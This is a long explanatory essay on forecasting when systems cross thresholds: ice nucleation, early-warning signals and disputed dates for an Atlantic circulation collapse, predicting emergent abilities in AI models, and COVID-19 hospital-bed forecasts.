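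First-order transitions such as freezing can be silent because the old state remains stable after the new one becomes possible. Small droplets of very pure water can stay liquid down to nearly −40 °C. To freeze, they need a first crystal of ice, and a small crystal has a lot of surface for its volume. Making the surface costs energy, while turning the interior into ice releases it. For a ball of ice of radius *r*, the net cost is

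**4πr²s − (4/3)πr³g**

where *s* is the cost per unit of surface and *g* is the gain per unit of volume. The cost rises until *r* = 2*s*/*g* and then falls. Crystals smaller than that tend to melt and larger ones grow, so freezing has to wait until random motion happens to assemble a crystal of the critical size.

The barrier to freezing is the highest value of this cost, 16π*s*³/(3*g*²). At 0 °C the gain *g* is zero and the barrier is infinite. Below that, *g* grows roughly in proportion to the number of degrees below freezing, so the barrier at −20 °C is about a quarter of the barrier at −10 °C. A speck of dust lowers the barrier much further by giving the ice a surface to form on.

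Water must cool below 0 °C to freeze at normal pressure, but that isn't sufficient. A forecaster who knew the threshold exactly and projected the temperature perfectly could still get the date of freezing badly wrong if they didn't also know how often a suitable trigger occurs and how that rate changes as the water gets colder.

### Records that someone chose because of a collapse

In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that had rested on a mathematics instructor's calculation. He had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. That is the chance that an innocent person would match, but the court needed the chance that a person who matched was innocent. In a large population, several innocent people may fit the description. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

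The same confusion can make a warning signal look far more useful than it is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lakes are about to tip and that nine of them show rising variance first. If 20% of the stable lakes show it too (the false alarm rate), that adds 198 warnings. Only 9 of the 207 warnings, about 4%, then come from lakes that are about to tip. That share falls further as tipping becomes rarer, and tipping may be quite rare. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a large analysis of field data seldom detected threshold-type responses in ecosystems.

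A further problem with historical records is that they can show warning signs before a collapse even when the system was not approaching a tipping point. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and kept conditions constant so that it was never approaching a tipping point. In 266 runs, the population still collapsed by chance. They examined the data just before each collapse, as a researcher might with a historical record, and found that many of these runs showed much stronger upward trends in variance or autocorrelation than the runs that survived.

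The apparent warnings came from the way chance collapses happen. The population always tends to return to its normal size, so it can reach the danger level only through a quick succession of losses. Successive values in such a run are similar, which raises the autocorrelation, and far from the normal size, which raises the variance. These signals should not count as successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because recovery was still more likely when a forecaster would have had to issue the warning. A follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), showed that any unusually large deviation can mislead in this way, whether or not a collapse follows.

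This bias weakens the evidence from the eight ancient climate shifts, because researchers studied those periods for their abrupt changes. The lake experiment avoids it because the ecologists chose their lake beforehand. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point. They found no sign of such an approach in any of the 266 runs, but warned that this method can be biased in the same way.

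### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict a tipping date from these signals concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. Its currents carry warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt they carry makes the water denser and helps it sink, so the circulation partly sustains itself. Rain and melting ice dilute the salt, and enough fresh water might shut the circulation down.

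Direct measurements of the Atlantic circulation covered too few years, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020, adjusted for global warming. They assumed that the circulation would tip in the same way as the fishery model and that the control parameter was moving towards the threshold at a steady rate.

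Near a threshold of that kind, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. If the variance has doubled, the recovery rate has halved, and only a quarter of the distance is left. A system that took 100 years to cover the other three quarters would, at the same pace, reach the threshold in another 33. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a more elaborate version of this reasoning to obtain a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109. Their earlier preprint had given 2057 as the most likely year, with an interval of 2034 to 2128. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, had judged a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence.

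The calculation is sensitive to small errors in the variance. With a record 50 times as long as the recovery time, the standard error of the variance is about 20%. In the example, a variance 20% lower than measured would leave 64 years instead of 33, and one 20% higher would leave 21. The confidence interval allows for such errors, but not for the possibility that the assumed type of threshold is wrong. Lohmann points out that in some simple models of the circulation, the recovery rate falls in proportion to the distance itself. A doubled variance would then mean that half the distance was left, which would take 100 years to cover.

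Even if the assumptions are right, the useful period of warning is short. In the model that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted to the data, a 50-year window can reliably reveal a rise in variance from about 59 years before the threshold. Because the window is centred on the year it describes, the analyst has the result 25 years later, about 34 years before the threshold. By their formula, the average wait for a random collapse falls from about 340,000 years when the rise first becomes detectable to 47 years when the threshold is 20 years away, so the circulation could easily collapse before reaching the threshold.

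Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that nobody could reliably calculate such a date from historical data. They objected to the modelling assumptions behind any extrapolation. In a conference abstract, they also pointed to changes in the coverage of ocean observations and to the methods scientists use to fill gaps. They argued that these uncertainties would be too large to predict the date even if the circulation were approaching a tipping point.

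The objection about coverage is serious. In 2021, Niklas Boers, one of the team, had reported warning signals in eight indicators of the circulation. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) attributed the rising variance in all eight to the growing number of measurements. The dataset used a smooth default value where nobody had measured the ocean, so real measurements appeared as sudden fluctuations. The critics also took climate models that showed no warning signals and sampled them as patchily as the ocean had been measured historically, and false signals appeared.

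*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used a reconstruction of the South Atlantic and gave a mean date of 2050. AMOC is the standard abbreviation for the circulation. The estimate seems to support the earlier result, but its authors acknowledged that the agreement might be a coincidence.

Later work has not settled whether a collapse is approaching. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found that in 34 climate models the circulation weakened but survived extreme warming and extreme additions of fresh water, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. Boers, Ben-Yami and others, however, concluded in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) that the threshold is getting closer. This is compatible with their criticism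 of the dates, since evidence of a declining recovery rate can show that a system is moving towards a threshold without showing how far away the threshold is. Even the direction of change is disputed, and a September 2026 preprint is titled *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*.

Some oceanographers now look for precursors that follow from the physics of the Atlantic circulation. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, proposed tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They found that the standard statistical signals in their simulated collapse depended on which period they analysed. van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found another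 candidate in a detailed simulation, where the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation failed. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted north since 1993. These signals are more clearly connected to the cause of a collapse than variance is, but their lead times come from simulations, and nobody has observed a collapse to check them against.

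### How people find a threshold

Warning signals rarely show how far away a threshold is, so forecasters usually have to locate it some other way. When the same transition happens many times, they can find the threshold from past cases, as when doctors record many seizures or ecologists compare many lakes. There is no such series of cases for the ocean circulation or for transformative AI.

When scientists know a system's equations well, they can find its threshold from theory instead of repeated observation. The fishery threshold of 2.604 comes from the model, so no real fish stock had to collapse to reveal it. Epidemiologists know that an outbreak grows when each case infects more than one other person. Climate scientists can write down much of the physics of the Atlantic, but their models still disagree widely about how much fresh water would stop its circulation.

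Researchers can also experiment on smaller systems. In models of animals living in scattered patches of habitat, local populations recover more slowly from a disturbance as the whole species approaches extinction, so a harmless test on one patch could reveal a danger to the species. AI researchers can train small neural networks repeatedly and study the ones that learn a skill abruptly. But the results are hard to scale up. Lohmann notes that large systems may fail in pieces, as in simulations where only the northern or southern part of Greenland's ice sheet collapses. Size can also change the effective threshold. A tiny droplet of pure water may still be liquid at −35 °C, but a pond freezes close to zero because it contains plenty of dust.

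## Looking for hidden signs of a coming ability in AI models

Unlike climate scientists, AI developers can train dozens of small models before they pay for a large one, and they can test the large one at any point during its training. This advantage gives them a fair chance of finding an early sign of an ability, if there is one. But scores on the usual tests can stay near zero until shortly before the ability becomes useful.

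Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle-like environments that humans can solve, rose sharply in 2026. In March the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% for frontier models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day on a harness with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. In March a forecaster had almost no trend in scores to extend. There may still have been signs of progress to find, because a model can get better at parts of a task while its score stays near zero.

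### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Wei and colleagues plotted the scores of several families of language models against training compute. On many tasks the scores stayed at the level of guessing and then rose well above it. The GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. Sums with four or five digits required the largest version, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities simply by extending the results of smaller models.

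One example shows how a lack of progress on a test can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault and proposed training a model with a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute.

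The compute needed for an ability can change with the training data and the model's design. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower some of the compute figures. They also described a technique for teaching models to follow instructions that seemed to help only at about 10²³ FLOP, until another team got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Anyone who had taken 10²³ FLOP as the threshold would have forecast the ability too late.

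### How marking can hide progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that a correct answer takes *L* steps, that the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that mistakes are independent. Then

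**chance that the whole answer is right = *p*^*L***

For a 50-step answer, this is 0.5% when the model is 90% accurate at each step, and 60.5% when it is 99% accurate.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.0014% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 1 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |

The average number of wrong steps roughly halves from row to row, so a researcher who counted mistakes would see steady progress. A researcher who gave credit only for perfect answers would see almost nothing in the first two rows. On a test of 200 questions, the 80% model would almost certainly score zero, and the 90% model would get about one question right. (The ARC-AGI-3 scores happen to cover a similar range, but that is no evidence that they rose for this reason.)

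Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by asking GPT-3 models of four sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they required a perfect answer, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted how many tokens had to be changed to correct each of the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. They also set many more questions and found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

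The researchers found the same pattern in other people's results. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking. One gave credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model rated the right option most likely. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the models by the probability they gave to the right option. The researchers also created a jump where nobody had reported one. Small networks they trained to reconstruct pictures improved gradually, but seemed to gain the skill abruptly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

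Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models still scoring near chance were already giving the right answers higher probability, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

### What the reply leaves standing

Users often need the whole answer to be correct, since a program with one wrong line may not run. If a model goes from 0.5% to 60% perfect answers, its usefulness has jumped, even if its accuracy at each step improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the best metric depends on what people want, and that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

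Their argument gives forecasters something to track before the jump. By the formula, half of all 50-step answers will be perfect when accuracy per step reaches 0.5^(1/50), or 98.6%. Forecasters who can measure and project that accuracy, and who know how many steps the task takes, can forecast when the answers will become useful. Measuring it requires some way of marking each step, which is easy for the digits of a sum but hard for a scientific argument. The formula also relies on mistakes being independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is false. A model that notices and corrects its own errors could produce far more perfect answers than the formula gives.

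Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked at the probability that models gave to the right answers on two common tests, MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. They still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. Both tests are multiple-choice, so errors multiplying over many steps could not have been the main cause. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think Schaeffer and his colleagues' work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

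The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks that the argument about metrics misses the point. He considers the emergence genuine because an ability belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from what the individual neurons do. He may be right, but a forecaster only needs to find a precursor of the ability and doesn't have to derive it from the neurons.

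### Testing for rare successes

When a model scores zero, the most direct response is to run more tests. If the model succeeds with probability *q* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*q*, so detecting a success rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tries. A researcher who sees 30,000 failures in a row can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000.

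*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) applies this idea to scaling curves. Once researchers have measured very low success rates in small models, they can plot those rates instead of a row of zeros. The authors acknowledged that on tasks that showed emergence, they had fitted curves to the results but had not yet predicted any. They also had not tried to predict the performance of models with 10 billion parameters or more.

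The extra warning may also be modest. In the 50-step task, a researcher who runs 1,000 tries is likely to see a perfect answer once the success rate reaches 0.3%, when the error rate per step is about 11%. With 30,000 tries, the ability becomes visible at an error rate of about 17%. Thirty times as much testing therefore gives less extra warning than the time it takes the error rate to halve. Testing on this scale also requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success, since nobody can read 30,000 proofs. Repeated tries reveal little on a multiple-choice test, where a model without the ability will often guess correctly.

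Even if a model does not change, outputs too rare to appear in testing can appear after release, because a company may test the model on a few thousand requests and users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict what might happen at that larger scale. Each request has some probability of producing a given behaviour, such as harmful instructions. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate this probability from the model itself, even if it is far too small to show up in ordinary tests. They then measure how the highest probabilities in the sample grow as they add requests, and extend that pattern to the number expected after release.

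Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 10 million would have a 1 in 100 chance. The input here is the number of requests rather than training compute, so the method forecasts what an existing model will do with more use. The forecast depends on the test requests resembling real ones. A user trying to provoke the behaviour may find requests much riskier than the pattern implies.

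### Predicting abilities from loss

Scaling laws already let researchers predict a model's loss, or prediction error, from the compute used to train it. If loss determined what a model could do, researchers could then predict its abilities from its loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives good evidence for this second step. Models with the same loss performed the same on various tasks, even when a small model had been trained on more data than a large one. The models all had the same data source, method of splitting text into tokens and network design.

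On certain tasks the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a specific level, whether the metric was continuous or all-or-nothing. Loss is therefore a better horizontal axis than model size, since it combines the effects of size and data in one number. But Du and colleagues say that extending the trend from models whose loss is still above the threshold will not predict the ability. A forecaster may know quite well when a future model will reach a loss of 2.0 and still not know what it will be able to do.

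Loss is also hard to compare between models trained on different text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later work found that loss tracks ability across changes in scale, network design and even how the text is split, as long as the training data stay fixed. Snell and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text, and measured the loss of both on the same separate sample. The newer series rose above chance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher loss than the older one. Companies often change their training data, so a loss threshold from last year's models may not apply to next year's.

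Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the expense of training new models by using the benchmark results of about 100 public ones. They found that a few underlying capability scores could account for much of the variation in these results. Families of models differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but the relation between the capability scores and performance on a given task was much the same for all of them. Several abilities that had looked emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against these scores, and the researchers could predict them from smaller models. They could also use simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over several steps.

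With so many models, there are more points along the curve, and some of what looked like a sudden jump turns out to be a gap in the data. The method is weaker when every available model is still near the bottom. A typical S-shaped curve has the formula

**score = *h* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*S* − *S*₀)))**

where *S* is capability, *S*₀ is the midpoint, *k* sets the steepness and *h* is the highest score that models will ever reach. Far below the midpoint this is almost exactly *h*e^(*k*(*S* − *S*₀)). A curve that will level off at 40% then looks the same as one that will reach 80% with a slightly later midpoint. The early data can show that the score is growing, and how fast, without showing where it will end up.

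### Bringing the jump forward

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means giving a trained model extra training on examples of one task, to get information from models that still score at chance. A fine-tuned model picks up the task at an earlier stage than a model that sees only a few examples in its instructions, and training on more examples moves that stage earlier still. The researchers used this shift to estimate when untuned models would manage the task.

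They started with saved copies of one small OpenLLaMA model, with 3 billion parameters, from different points in its training. They fine-tuned these copies on different numbers of examples and fitted a simple bent line to the results:

**performance = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B***

*B* is the floor, *A* is the slope after the bend, and *E* is the loss at which performance rises above the floor. They found that *E* changed regularly with the number of examples *D*, and described the relationship as *E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*. They extended this curve down to the few examples that fit in a model's instructions to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

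To check the predictions, they used larger OpenLLaMA models that had already acquired the abilities. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value. A nat is the usual unit of loss, and a model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method could work. The last column below converts their results into time, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has for frontier models.

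| Test | Compute needed, relative to the models used for the prediction | Lead time at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

A lead time of five to eleven months would help a developer decide what safeguards a new model needs. Forecasts can look much further ahead once an ability has started to appear. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted such abilities over a thousandfold increase in compute, which would take more than four years at the same rate of growth.

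They also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. They predicted that if Meta trained larger models on the same data, the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

The researchers ran the four tests on tasks they knew larger models had succeeded at, so the tests could not measure how often the method gives a false alarm by predicting an ability that never comes. They also do not know why fine-tuning brings an ability forward. It might speed up a real change in the network or only bring out something that was already there. They suspected that the method would work less well on tasks that combine many skills, which include most of the work that would make an AI system transformative.

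### How often extrapolation works

All these studies report successes on tasks that their authors selected. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on attempts to predict task performance from loss. After the usual transformations, the data closely fit the expected straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* adds that choosing metrics carefully removes only some of the irregularity. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others scores fall and then recover as models grow.

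Given the 39% figure, a forecaster should not assume a particular formula just because it fits a few small models well. The other tasks may still be predictable, since a curve can be regular without being a straight line.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including all three researchers who had found the 39%, replaced the formula with a small neural network that predicts other models' scores. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For each new run, the network received the scores from the first 20% of training and a detailed record of how well the model was predicting individual words, then forecast the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss, which the network did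 not have.

The predictor's uncertainty estimates were also sensible, with its 80% intervals containing the true score 77.6% of the time. It worked reasonably well on models with a different design and on tasks missing from its training. Curves fitted separately to each task cannot predict scores on unseen tasks.

These errors are less impressive when compared with those of a very simple rule. Always predicting a task's average score from past runs gave an error of 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 2.0 for the neural predictor. The average error can also hide missed jumps, the failures that matter most for forecasting sudden events. Missing a 40-point jump on one of the 66 tasks would add only about 0.6 points to the average error, so someone looking for jumps needs to know the errors on the tasks that jumped. The method also needs data from the first part of a training run, so a developer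 can use it for warnings during the run but not to forecast a model before its training starts.

### Signs inside the network

All the methods so far use a model's outputs, but researchers can also look for changes inside the network. The clearest cases come from a phenomenon called grokking. For example, a small network learning to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 7 = 4, soon memorises the sums in its training data but fails on new ones. Thousands of steps later (a step is one round of adjustments to the network), it starts to get new sums right, often quite abruptly. Researchers who analysed such networks found that the mechanism for the general solution had been forming while the networks were still failing on new sums. A quantity that tracks this hidden development is called a progress measure.

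Finding a progress measure, unlike detecting critical slowing down, usually requires some understanding of how the network does the task. As with any precursor, the measure's value depends on its lead time and its false alarm rate.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured both for a skill called induction. When "blue" reappears in a passage that earlier contained "blue kettle", a model with this skill predicts "kettle". The mechanism is well known. One part of the network, the previous-token head, records which word came before each word. Another part can then find the word marked as following "blue" and copy it. The second part can't work until the first has formed, so Howe used the previous-token head as a precursor.

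Howe trained 30 small networks that were identical except for their random starting values. They acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. His rule raised an alarm when the previous-token head reached a set strength, which happened a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training time. The order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the networks acquired the skill, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). A rule based on the loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median lead time was only 50 steps because it was detecting the jump as it happened.

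The range of arrival times was fairly narrow. Someone who knew the range could have predicted 6,525 steps for every network and never been wrong by more than 875. The alarm improved on this with intervals only 300 steps wide, which were correct for all 15 networks Howe had kept aside for testing. The same rule then gave correct intervals for all 10 slightly wider networks and for 9 out of 10 networks that learned a different artificial language.

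The most useful part of the study is its test for false alarms. Howe trained 15 networks that could not acquire the skill. Ten were trained on text with no repetition to learn from, and five had only one layer, too few for the mechanism. None set off the alarm, which is encouraging, but with only 15 cases the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 18%.

Howe then designed a language to make his own rule fail. Knowing the previous word was useful in this language even without induction, so the previous-token head would form whether or not induction was possible. He trained ten networks on it, none of which could learn induction, and the simple rule gave a false alarm for all ten. The head had been a reliable sign in the first experiment only because it had no use there apart from induction. A stricter rule, which Howe had specified beforehand, also required some early improvement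 on repeated text. It gave no false alarms in either kind of language, and its median lead time in the new one was 1,900 steps.

The fixed lead time was also unreliable. When Howe halved the size of the adjustments that the network makes at each step, the gap between alarm and arrival became 2.27 times as long. The timing of the alarm was much more stable as a proportion of the time the skill took to arrive. This proportion was about 84% across 80 runs, and a rule based on it was correct for all five new networks. If the same proportion held in a large training run where an ability arrived on day 100, the alarm would come on about day 84. Nobody knows whether the proportion would hold in such a run, and Howe could not explain why it was 84%.

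His earlier tests on grokking were less encouraging. Using 466 training runs, he built a forecaster that gave 10,400 steps of warning under normal conditions but failed when he changed the training method. Another signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but new runs showed that it was responding mostly to his changes to the training, not to the coming ability. In one group of networks that learned arithmetic, no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5%, because the networks that would never succeed showed more signs of progress than those about to succeed.

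This is a single-author preprint about one skill in very small models, and other researchers had already worked out the mechanism behind that skill. Howe recorded his predictions in his own public repository rather than with an independent body, and he trained the models on one consumer graphics card. He did find the precursor forming before the skill in three families of public language models, but the saved copies of those models were too far apart in training to measure the lead time precisely.

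To apply the method to a frontier model, developers would need two things they mostly lack. They would need to know the ability's precursor, which nobody knows for most of the abilities that worry people. They would also need comparison models that cannot acquire the ability, to measure the false alarm rate. A company usually trains one frontier model at a time and cannot afford to train a second just to test for false alarms. Howe suggests building a library of models deliberately blocked from acquiring an ability, which companies could start with smaller models.

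## A case with a known threshold: outbreaks and hospital beds

During an outbreak, hospital managers need to know when they will run out of beds. They can forecast that date from the number of infections, much as AI forecasters try to forecast a date from training compute. The managers' task is easier because they know how many beds they have and roughly how infections turn into admissions. They also find out within weeks whether a forecast was right, so there is now a long record of how well these forecasts work.

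### Why outbreaks take off at R = 1

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is 1.1, then 100 cases lead to 110 in the next generation of infections, 121 in the one after, and about 673 after 20 generations. If *R* is 0.9, the same 100 cases lead to 90, then 81, and about 12 after 20 generations. People still infect each other when *R* is below 1, but each chain of infections dies out.

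The speed of growth also depends on the serial interval, which is the time between one person falling ill and the people they infect falling ill. Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, put it at around four days for COVID-19. Roughly,

**doubling time = serial interval × ln 2 / ln *R***

With a four-day interval, cases double in about a week if *R* is 1.5, but take 29 days if *R* is 1.1.

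Immunity lowers *R*. Epidemiologists write *R*₀ for the value in a population with no immunity. If a share *p* of people are immune, *R* = *R*₀(1 − *p*), which falls below 1 once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*₀. For measles, *R*₀ is often put at about 15, so about 93% of people need to be immune. If immunity in a town falls from 95% to 92%, *R* rises from 0.75 to 1.2, and a visitor with measles who would once have caused a small cluster can now start a large outbreak. Doctors in the town may see no measles until the visitor arrives. *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold* lists falling vaccination as one way a population can cross this threshold, along with slower changes such as a rising birth rate.

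Whether *R* is above 1 determines whether an outbreak grows. Whether the hospital fills up depends on a separate threshold, its number of beds.

### From infection to a hospital bed

People who catch COVID-19 take about five days on average to develop symptoms, and those who need a hospital usually go some days later. Forecasters learn about each stage late. A laboratory may take several days to report a positive test, and longer when the health system is under strain. According to *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, the gap between diagnosis and admission also varies. Some people test positive days before they need a bed, while others learn they have the virus after going to hospital for another reason. Home tests, which became common in 2021 and 2022, also changed the pattern. Deaths come several weeks after infection, so forecasters who rely on death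 counts see the outbreak as it was weeks earlier.

The number of occupied beds also lags behind admissions. If every patient stays *L* days and admissions grow at a continuous rate *g*, then

**occupied beds = today's admissions × (1 − e^(−*gL*)) / *g***

With eight-day stays and admissions that double every seven days, there are about 5.5 patients in hospital for each person admitted today, compared with eight if admissions were steady. So if admissions stayed at today's level, the number of patients would still rise by 45% over the next eight days.

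### Working out the date

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 beds for patients with a new disease and 400 of them are full. The formula for a crossing date gives log₂(1,000/400), or 1.32, doublings until all the beds are full. The table assumes a serial interval of four days.

| Doubling time | *R* | Days until the hospital is full | Patients in hospital at the last moment for preventing an overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
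| 5 days | 1.74 | 6.6 | 250 |
| 7 days | 1.49 | 9.3 | 371 |
| 10 days | 1.32 | 13.2 | 500 |

The last column assumes that people go into hospital exactly ten days after infection, so everyone who will arrive in the next ten days already has the virus. If patients double every seven days and all infection stopped today, the hospital would still have 1,077 patients on the tenth day. The managers would have had to stop the spread when there were 371 patients and almost two thirds of the beds were empty. No real lockdown stops all infection at once, so they would have needed to act even sooner.

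Reporting delays further shorten the time left. If the figure of 400 is three days old, the current number is about 538, and the hospital has 6.3 days left rather than 9.3. Building another 1,000 beds would delay the overflow by only seven days, one doubling time.

### The first forecasts of 2020

The best-known early attempt to forecast such an overflow came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). According to the University of Washington, its researchers built their model because hospitals and state governments wanted to know when COVID-19 would overwhelm them. *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020), released in late March, predicted that the United States would be short 64,175 beds (95% interval 7,977 to 251,059) at the peak in the second week of April. The forecast assumed that social distancing would continue.

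IHME's researchers fitted a curve to the deaths so far and used it to calculate how many more people would die and how many hospital beds patients would need, without modelling how the virus spreads. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that most transmission models at the time projected millions of deaths and could not account for how people and governments would respond. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that deaths also seemed a better guide than cases, because places with few tests tended to save them for very ill people.

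These were sensible reasons, but the method had a serious weakness. The model had limited ability to capture slow declines or a resurgence, according to a Johns Hopkins review of it, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*. The broadcaster KQED quoted critics led by Britta Jewell, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, who called the model's "appearance of certainty" seductive.

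The critics were right that the first version of the IHME model was too certain. *Learning as We Go* (2020) found that daily deaths fell outside its 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states. A well-calibrated interval would miss about 5% of the time. Updates to the model did not make its central estimates more accurate. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) found that its predictions for intensive-care beds in New York were highly inaccurate until early May, when the wave was already subsiding. In April, IHME forecast about 60,000 American deaths in the first wave. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* reports that the country passed that figure before the month ended and had over 125,000 confirmed deaths by July 1.

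Some of the trouble came from estimating hospital beds from deaths. Officials in Hawaii used the model to help decide whether to set up extra hospital space in hotels or a convention centre. Very few people had died there, so IHME used the average ratio of hospital patients to deaths from the seven American locations with the most cases, as *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* describes. Nobody could yet check whether that ratio was right for Hawaii.

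The philosophy paper *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends IHME on the grounds that readers mistook its conditional projection for a forecast. The model projected what would happen if certain assumptions held. That is a reasonable defence of the totals for the whole wave, which depended on months of social distancing. It is less convincing for the misses reported in *Learning as We Go*, which came out in April 2020 and could only have covered the first few weeks. On May 4 IHME itself switched from pure curve fitting to a hybrid that included a model of transmission, according to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*.

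### Scoring forecasts every week

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research teams sent in forecasts every week, and the Hub stored them before anyone knew the outcome. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

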